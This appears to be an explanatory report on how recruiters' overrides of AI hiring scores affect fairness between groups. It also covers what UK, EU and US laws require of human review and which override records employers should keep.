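| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced by the AI | 100 (20%) | 120 (24%) | 0.83 |
| Low scorers whom recruiters advanced | 10 | 20 | |
| High scorers whom recruiters rejected | 25 | 15 | |
| Advanced after overrides | 85 (17%) | 125 (25%) | 0.68 |

The scores pass the comparison and the final decisions fail it. The gap after the overrides is also too large to put down to chance. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

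z = (0.25 − 0.17) ÷ √(0.21 × 0.79 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 3.1

Here 0.21 is the share of all applicants who advanced. For the scores alone, z was 1.5, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

Recruiters made 35 overrides in each group, so the company wouldn't find the problem by comparing override rates. The overrides differed in direction. Recruiters advanced 5.3% of the men with low scores but only 2.5% of the women, and they rejected 12.5% of the men with high scores but 25% of the women. The company would have failed the comparison with either kind of override alone. The ratio would have been 0.79 with only the upward overrides and 0.71 with only the downward ones.

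These figures show that overrides widened the gap, but not whether the overrides were wrong. The AI may have given some of the 25 women credit for experience they didn't have. To check, the company could remove names and other signs of gender from the 40 rejected applications and ask a second reader to judge them.

Overrides can also narrow a gap. Suppose the AI instead lowers scores for career breaks, which more of the women have taken, and advances 70 women and 120 men, a ratio of 0.58. Recruiters read the low-scoring applications and advance another 35 women and 5 men who have taken breaks but meet every requirement. The totals are then 105 women and 125 men, a ratio of 0.84. Auditing only the final decisions would not reveal the fault in the scores, which would harm women again as soon as recruiters got too busy to read low-scoring applications.

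### Fair advice and biased overrides

Hiring decisions can be biased even when the model is fair. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 51% of participants said they preferred male applicants and 60% preferred Germans, although Italians tended to favour Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues found that advice from the model that ignored gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Participants overrode this model's advice to suit their own preferences, which influenced their choices as much as they did without AI.

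Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, compared traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using employment records and job applications. Diversity fell when the company used the algorithm, although the company had wanted it to rise. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to how managers and the algorithm interacted, and much less to bias in the algorithm itself.

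### Gender balance at Jobindex

The study of the Danish job portal Jobindex is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers compared the candidates the AI recommended with those recruiters contacted from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the AI's list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos, ages and genders from the recruiters.

The researchers divided the share of available women who were chosen by the share of available men who were chosen. A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be chosen, and a ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be chosen.

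| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted when recruiters checked the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| Of these, found on the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters' choices from the AI's list are the closest thing here to overrides. For the jobs where recruiters checked the list, the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters picked from it had a ratio of 0.79. The AI may have learned a bias from when recruiters could still see names and photos. Closer attention may also have raised the ratio. In the combined process, the ratio rose from 0.73 for the candidates recruiters saw to 0.78 for those they clicked on and 0.85 for those they contacted.

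The two ways of working are harder to compare, because the AI's recommendations were already slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters chose to check the list. The comparison group for the ratios is everyone with a CV online, qualified for the job or not, so a ratio below 1 doesn't prove unfair treatment. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, and the researchers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names.

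There are also large differences between occupations that the averages don't show. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same field, men had the advantage in about 85% of 87 job categories. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio was only 0.73. In executive management, where men had 75% of the CVs, it was 1.39 in women's favour. An employer's overall average could likewise fail to show that overrides help women in one department and harm them in another.

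Better balance didn't seem to make the choices worse, because candidates were no less likely to respond positively to jobs where recruiters had contacted a more balanced group.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Courts provide some of the best evidence on how officials' departures from a score affect different groups. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants' risk before trial. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores, though judges could still require it.

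In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. The recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, the two groups were treated similarly at these risk levels.

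If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to face money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have missed nearly two thirds of it.

Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often for all defendants. When Albright accounted for these differences, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize earlier work by Albright, which also found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) focuses on the recommendation's overall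 effect and omits the comparison by race, so the racial result deserves some caution.

Overrides could put Black applicants at a disadvantage even if no recruiter treats applicants differently by race. Suppose recruiters at one branch interview every applicant with a high score, while those at another reject a third of high scorers. If high-scoring Black applicants are more likely than other high scorers to apply to the second branch, they will be rejected more often across the company. The company should therefore compare branches as well as individual recruiters.

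Evidence from child welfare is mixed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites research in which call workers helped narrow racial gaps by adjusting how they responded to risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing a risk-scoring tool in Allegheny County did not significantly change the gaps between groups.

### When many employers use the same vendor

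Bommasani and colleagues also compared racial groups in their data on pymetrics, which sells game-based assessments. The four million applications went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a Black-to-White ratio of 0.90.

The results were worse for some individual positions. About 11% of the positions with enough data failed the four-fifths comparison for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions failed, and those received 15% of their applications. The true numbers may be higher, because most applicants didn't state their race. The researchers recommend auditing each position separately, whereas official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors combine data from several employers.

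The study also found that among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Since the models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average, only about 3% would be rejected four times if each decision were independent (0.418⁴ = 0.03). Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% every time, again more than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, which didn't share a single screening system, and repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict.

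*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes the extreme case in which every company uses the same system and criteria, so each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere. The pymetrics models were not that uniform. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant received recommendations from at least 52. But people apply to only a few jobs, often similar ones. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

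Recruiters' overrides could break this pattern, depending on how many low-scoring applications recruiters open. Suppose four employers use the same vendor, and a qualified applicant gets a wrongly low score at all four. If each employer's recruiters open 5% of low-scoring applications and notice 60% of the errors in them, each employer has a 3% chance of correcting the score. The chance that at least one of the four corrects it is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. If recruiters open half of the low-scoring applications, that chance rises to 76%.

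This calculation assumes that recruiters judge independently, but they may share the same prejudices or all be influenced by the same low score. Bommasani and colleagues don't know how employers used the recommendations, though they believe few low scorers advanced. They cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half. Overrides are therefore more likely to help when there are fewer applicants.

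An employer could also report its corrections to the vendor so that other employers benefit. This makes sense for a factual error, such as a game result recorded for the wrong person. Reporting a recruiter's opinion would be risky, because one biased override could then affect the applicant at every employer that uses the vendor.

### Giving similar applicants the same correction

If a recruiter's reason for an override names a criterion, such as "supervised staff outside logistics", the employer can look for other applicants who meet it and check whether recruiters treated them the same way.

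Suppose the logistics company's recruiters gave this reason for 16 of the 20 low-scoring men they advanced and 8 of the 10 women. The company then searches all applications the AI scored below the cut-off and finds 40 men and 40 women with this experience. Recruiters had credited 40% of these men for it but only 20% of the women. If the company also credits the rest, another 24 men and 32 women advance, and the ratio rises from 0.68 to 0.79.

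The downward overrides also need checking. Suppose 14 of the 25 women and 3 of the 15 men were rejected for reasons unrelated to any criterion, such as "might not suit the team". Reversing these rejections brings the totals to 131 women and 152 men, a ratio of 0.86. The company reaches this result by applying the same rule to everyone, regardless of gender.

This approach has drawbacks. The company now has 73 more people to interview, so it may have to raise the cut-off for everyone. It must also decide whether supervising staff elsewhere is good preparation for the job, because giving nobody credit for it would be just as consistent. A search of the applications finds only the experience that people included, so an applicant who mentioned it on the phone has an advantage over one nobody called.

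A recruiter's reason for an override can relate to a hiring criterion and still be a poor reason. The paper *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better bail decisions than an algorithm. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. An employer can check whether the reasons its recruiters give most often predict success in the job.

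Audits should compare groups at each stage, before and after overrides, and count upward and downward overrides separately. If a single job has too few applicants for a reliable result, the company can combine similar jobs or several months of data. It should still check for differences between those jobs or months, since good results in one job can hide bad ones in another.

### Consistency and individual judgement

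People who want few overrides argue that applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same treatment, and that exceptions often go to people the decision-maker likes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites an estimate that following a model in bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while reducing racial disparities.

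The same paper gives reasons to keep human discretion. Data may be wrong, a case may be unusual, and people may consider an individual human decision more legitimate. A score can also be consistently harsh on one group. According to research cited in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), strictly following a risk tool in Virginia would have meant relatively longer sentences for young defendants. Judges took age into account in other ways, but they also considered gender and race, so the discretion that could protect young people could also allow prejudice.

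People who seem to judge each case individually may be following simple rules. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a study that analysed British bail decisions as a short series of simple questions. A recruiter who rejects everyone with a career break is also following a simple rule, but nobody has written it down or tested it.

Employers can avoid much of the conflict between consistency and individual judgment by asking recruiters to be consistent in their reasons rather than their results. A recruiter can still override a score because of an unusual fact about one applicant, as long as the same fact would count for anyone else. If no other applicant shares that fact, the employer can ask one of the recruiter's colleagues whether it would justify the override for an applicant from another group.

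Consistency is less desirable across a whole job market than within one employer. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) warns that a large vendor's tool can keep the same people out of many jobs, sometimes for arbitrary reasons. Applicants benefit when each employer treats them consistently but different employers look for different things.

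## What the law requires of human review, and the records to keep

None of the main laws on AI in hiring sets a minimum number of overrides. They ask instead whether a person could have changed the decision, how much the score influenced it, and what the employer told the applicant. The answers vary by place, and several rules have yet to take effect. This was the position in early December 2026:

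| Rule | What it asks about the person's role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Was a person meaningfully involved in the decision? | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Was the decision based solely on automated processing? | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can a competent person disregard or override the output? | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
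| California's privacy rules | Did a person with authority analyse the output and other relevant information? | Employers already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Does the score count for more than any other factor? | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Did the tool materially influence the decision? | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

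### The UK test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The rules cover "significant" decisions, which have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and the ICO counts fit scores as profiling.

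The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A recruiter's click alone does not meet this test. The review must meet it for every candidate, including those with low scores.

The timing of human review matters because some employers check scores only after rejecting people. If a recruiter overrides a low score a week after the software sent a rejection email, the applicant may benefit, but the original decision was still automated. Similarly, reading a random sample of low-scoring applications adds no human involvement for anyone outside the sample.

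Employers that limit overrides may leave recruiters without the authority they need. If recruiters can change a score by no more than 10 points and can't advance anyone below the cut-off, they have no real influence over an applicant who is 20 points short. Someone with wider authority would have to consider that application. Choosing the criteria and weights doesn't count as human involvement in the decision because, as the ICO points out, people do this long before any decision about a particular applicant.

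All this is the regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree. The Act also lets the government define meaningful involvement through regulations. Employers should check the final wording of the ICO's more detailed guidance, which was under consultation until 29 May 2026, according to *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, by the law firm Freeths.

### A pass mark and a ranked list

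The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a typical case. A tool gives each candidate a fit score, automatically rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers invite the highest scorers to interview and manually reject the others, without considering every application. The ICO treats both the tool's rejections and the managers' rejections as solely automated decisions.

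Suppose a bus company uses a tool like this for 300 applications to be a depot supervisor.

| Applicants | Number | What happens | Meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the pass mark | 180 | The software emails a rejection | No |
| Above it, application unread | 90 | The manager rejects them all at once | No |
| Above it, read and rejected | 15 | The manager weighs the score, answers and CV | Yes |
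| Above it, read and invited | 15 | The manager weighs the score, answers and CV | Yes |

The company made 285 rejections, 270 of them solely automated. The manager may have overridden 5 of the 30 scores they looked at, a fairly high rate, but those overrides don't change the status of the other 270 decisions.

The ICO doesn't count automatic rejections based on simple yes/no questions as automated decision-making, because a person set the required answers in advance.

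### Safeguards when nobody reviews the application

An employer that fails the test hasn't necessarily broken the law. It can change its process, or it can accept that it makes automated decisions and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require the employer to give applicants information about the decision and let them make their case, get a person to intervene and contest the result.

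According to the law firm DLA Piper, the ICO also expects employers to have a lawful basis for using the data, explain clearly how the software works and what its results may lead to, test for bias, and assess in detail the risks to applicants' data. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, the employer generally needs either the applicant's explicit consent or both a legal or contractual need for the decision and a substantial public interest.

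DLA Piper expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to choose the safeguards, because the standard of meaningful human involvement in every decision is hard to meet. The bus company would need nine hours to read the other 270 applications at two minutes each. If 5% of those applicants asked for a review instead, and each review took ten minutes, the company would need a little over two hours.

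Reviewing scores only when applicants ask is cheaper but corrects fewer errors. An applicant whose CV the software misread probably doesn't know it and so has little reason to ask for a review. The employer can therefore comply with the law and still leave most wrongly low scores in place.

*Humans in the lead*, a report on human review in the UK, explains that a review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and can also be a legal duty in its own right (LOTI and Shoosmiths, 2026). LOTI, a technology body for London councils, and Shoosmiths, a law firm, say that review should be timely, meaningful and competent. A review that starts after the depot has hired its supervisor is hardly timely, so the company should handle requests for review while the job is still open.

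### The EU's GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's version of Article 22 is stricter than the UK's new one. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The UK had much the same rule until it adopted what Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* calls a more permissive framework. The European Commission proposed rewording the EU's Article 22 in November 2025, so employers should check the current text.

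A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to avoid Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to a refusal in almost every case, so counting only the lender's decision would have left a gap in the law's protection.

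The case was about credit, but its reasoning seems to apply to a screening score that recruiters nearly always follow. Unlike SCHUFA, which scored people for its own business, a hiring vendor often handles the data on the employer's behalf. When it does, the employer is likely to be responsible for the score as well as the rejection.

Overrides could help an employer show that its recruiters don't draw strongly on the scores. Suppose recruiters read 400 low-scoring applications and reject 396 of them. On its own, this looks much like the SCHUFA case. The employer would need evidence, such as notes made before the recruiters saw the scores, that they had good independent reasons for those rejections. It would have a stronger case if they had advanced 60 of the 400.

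### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act addresses overrides more directly. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 14(4), the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to choose not to use it in a particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

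A tool could probably meet this last requirement without letting recruiters edit scores, as long as they can make a decision that goes against the score. But the article also requires that recruiters be able to interpret the score. A recruiter who sees only a total of 46, with no indication of how the software reached it, can override the score but may not be able to interpret it.

Article 26 requires employers, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also monitor the system, tell applicants that they are using it, and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months, if they control those logs. The duty to provide support seems to rule out asking one recruiter to review 1,500 applications in an afternoon, although the Act sets no maximum workload.

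These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Many articles still give the old start date of August 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR already applies.

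### Two sets of rules in California

No US federal law requires private employers to have a person review AI scores, but some states and cities have their own rules. California has two sets of rules that treat human involvement very differently.

The first comes from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, and applies to larger businesses. It covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning technology used to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. FTI Consulting's *Navigating Algorithmic Accountability Under CCPA Article 11* notes that an employee who just ticks a box doesn't meet this standard.

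Without human involvement, the business has to notify people before it uses the technology, explain it on request and usually let them opt out. One exception to the opt-out applies if the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer also has to understand the output and be able to change the decision, according to Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*.

An earlier CPPA draft was much broader, covering any technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. That would have included most AI screening. Greenlining (2025), a racial justice organization, objected that the narrower version implied that a bare minimum of human involvement made a system free from risk. The agency answered that technology used without human involvement carries the higher risk. The final wording requires more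 than a bare minimum, but a recruiter who meets all three conditions may still follow the score most of the time.

The second set of rules, from California's Civil Rights Council, has been in force since October 2025. It covers automated systems that only help people make employment decisions, as well as those that decide alone. Employers must keep these systems' input and output data for at least four years. Careful human review can therefore exempt a large employer from the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions, but not from keeping these records.

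### Weight and influence in New York City and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144 applies if an employer relies on a screening score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer combines a screening score, a work sample and an interview rating. The law covers the score if the weights are 50%, 30% and 20% respectively, but may not if they are 30%, 40% and 30%. If the employer also uses the score as a cut-off before anyone does a work sample, the score alone decides who passes that first stage, so the official weights don't exempt it.

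An employer covered by the law must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates in advance. The employer doesn't have to let anyone override the score. The law may encourage employers to overstate recruiters' influence, since a score with less weight may need no audit. An override log could help show whether such a claim is true.

The penalties are up to $1,500 per violation, and each day can count as a new violation, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. In December 2025, a state comptroller's audit criticised the city's enforcement.

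Colorado repealed its broad 2024 AI law before it took effect. From 1 January 2027, its replacement, SB 26-189, will apply to decisions that automated tools "materially influence", unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The law's definition of such tools includes those whose scores or rankings only guide or assist a decision (Baker Botts, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*). An employer therefore can't assume it is exempt because a recruiter makes the final choice.

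Colorado's new AI law drops the old law's requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mainly notice, record-keeping and human review or reconsideration, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. The state's attorney general must finish the detailed rules before the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Employers should check those rules before designing a review process for Colorado applicants.

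### Mobley v. Workday

One issue in the best-known US lawsuit over AI screening is whether human decisions protect a vendor from liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

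In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Lin let the main claims go ahead. Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, the employers had delegated part of their hiring to its software. Mobley also alleged that one application he submitted at 12:55 a.m. was rejected less than an hour later.

Workday then argued that its AI couldn't reject anyone without some participation by the employer, and so made no recommendations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did not accept this in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Mobley claimed that the AI took part in decisions, which covers more than automatic rejection. Someone the software rated "low" could have a claim even if a recruiter made the final decision. But software that only applied criteria chosen by the employer would be no different from a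 spreadsheet, and Workday wouldn't be liable for it as an agent.

The order allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. It didn't decide whether the software had discriminated against any of them.

The plaintiffs have since asked the court to let them represent much larger groups of applicants. According to Duane Morris lawyers in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, one of the plaintiffs' arguments is that many rejections came very soon after the application, often at night or on weekends, which points to automated decisions rather than individual human review.

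Workday replied on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

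Both sides need better evidence for their arguments about human decisions. A rejection sent at 1:50 a.m. may come from an automatic rule, a recruiter working late or an email scheduled the afternoon before. A record of who opened the application, and when, could show which. An employer's argument that "recruiters decide" is much stronger if its recruiters often advance people with low grades than if they almost never open those applications.

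Workday's defence should worry its customers because it places the responsibility on them. Employers can't safely answer a discrimination claim by blaming the software. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence.

### What an override log can prove

An override log can show that a particular person changed a particular score before the decision took effect and gave a job-related reason. That is good evidence about that decision, but it proves nothing about the scores nobody changed, which are usually the great majority.

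An override button shows only that the software allows a correction. Recruiters may not have the time, training or permission to make one, and a low override rate doesn't show whether they do.

Setting a target override rate would make the evidence worse. Suppose the bus company tells recruiters to override 5% of scores. A recruiter who has reviewed 100 applications without an override could meet the target on the last day of the month by raising five scores from 82 to 84, which wouldn't change any decisions. If the original scores were right, the recruiter would also have added five false entries to the log.

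In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO asks employers to log overrides and the reasons for them. It also says reviewers should have manageable caseloads, suitable training and enough independence to influence senior managers. If a reviewer turns out to be unreliable, employers should be able to review that person's decisions again, which requires a log that identifies their cases. The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which employers feed in misleading information to check that human review is meaningful. Like planting applications with known errors, this tests whether reviewers would notice a wrong score, which a log can't show.

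### What to record

An employer should log agreements with the score as well as overrides, because most disputes will be about rejected applicants. Here are two possible entries from the bus company, where the pass mark is 50 and managing staff counts for 30% of the score.

| Field | An override | An agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Recruiter 14, can advance or reject | Recruiter 14, can advance or reject |
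| What the reviewer saw | CV, answers, score for each criterion | CV, answers, score for each criterion |
| Score and version | 46, role profile 3, software release of 2 November | 41, role profile 3, software release of 2 November |
| Action | Managing staff raised from 20 to 70 | Rejected, score unchanged |
| Reason | Supervised nine drivers as "duty controller" | No supervisory work in the CV or answers |
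| Time | Opened 10:02, decided 10:05 | Opened 10:06, decided 10:08 |
| Effect | Score rises to 61, invited to interview | Rejection sent at 16:00 |

The version matters because the same application can get a different score after someone edits the role profile or the vendor updates the software. Without a record of the version, the company couldn't explain a year later why the first applicant scored 46. The original score should stay in the entry for the same reason.

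The recorded decision times help to show whether anyone read the application. Two minutes on a CV is believable, while 90 rejections in the same minute are strong evidence that nobody considered the applications individually. The company should record those rejections as a bulk action and provide the safeguards for automated decisions. It shouldn't have the software space them out to hide what happened.

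The effect field shows whether an override changed a decision or only a score. It also shows whether the correction came before or after the rejection, and the UK test depends on that timing.

Some facts apply to the whole job and need recording only once. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* recommends showing whether an assessment was one input, a cut-off, a ranking or a major factor in who moved forward. An employer in New York City needs this information to work out whether the law applies. The record should also include the role profile's weights and the reviewers' instructions.

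Writing a reason for each of the bus company's 285 rejections would take about an hour and a half, at 20 seconds each. Choosing from a short list would be quicker, as long as the software doesn't fill in a default reason.

### Privacy, retention and disclosure

A detailed log helps the employer explain its decisions, but it also adds to the personal data the employer holds. For example, a recruiter might truthfully explain an override by writing "the gap in 2024 was for cancer treatment". Most later readers of the log don't need this sensitive health data, so the recruiter could write "explained career gap, meets experience requirement" instead. Applicants in the UK and EU can generally ask for a copy of the data an employer holds about them, including comments like these, so recruiters should write reasons they would be willing to show the applicant.

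The log also lets the employer monitor recruiters, because it records how long they spend on each application and how often they disagree with the software. Recruiters should know how the employer will use this information. If the employer uses it to rank them by speed, they have a reason to stop reading carefully.

Employers need data on gender, ethnicity or age to compare how overrides affect different groups. They should store this data separately from the entries that recruiters see and give access only to the people who run the audit.

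How long an employer must keep records depends on where it recruits. Federal rules generally require US private employers to keep application records for one year, and longer if someone files a charge of discrimination. California requires automated-decision data to be kept for at least four years, and the EU's AI Act will require system logs to be kept for at least six months. UK and EU data protection law sets no fixed period for hiring records but bars employers from keeping personal data longer than they need it. An employer that recruits in several places should set the period by location instead of applying the longest one to everybody. When the period ends, the employer can delete the individual entries and keep totals that identify no one, such as the number of overrides for each criterion.

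The log may also be used in court, where it could show that recruiters corrected the same fault for a year while the employer did nothing. Some employers may prefer to record less for this reason, but they would then have little evidence to counter a suspicious pattern of midnight rejections, and a regulator could reasonably doubt that any review took place. Acting on the repeated corrections and recording what changed is a better way to reduce the risk.

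Lawyers can keep some evidence confidential. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that in May 2026 the court in Mobley refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests, which were run to provide legal advice. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under a lawyer's direction. An ordinary override log is unlikely to get the same protection, because recruiters create it as part of their daily work. However, an employer that wants to use its bias test results as a defence would probably have to disclose them.

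The same ruling affects who has to produce the records. The court found that Workday didn't control its customers' applicant data and couldn't be forced to hand it over. The plaintiffs had also sent demands to other companies, some of which replied that the data should come from Workday. An employer's contract with the vendor should specify who must produce the records, who stores the log, how long it stays available and in what form the employer can export it. Otherwise, the employer may lose the evidence of its recruiters' decisions when it changes software.
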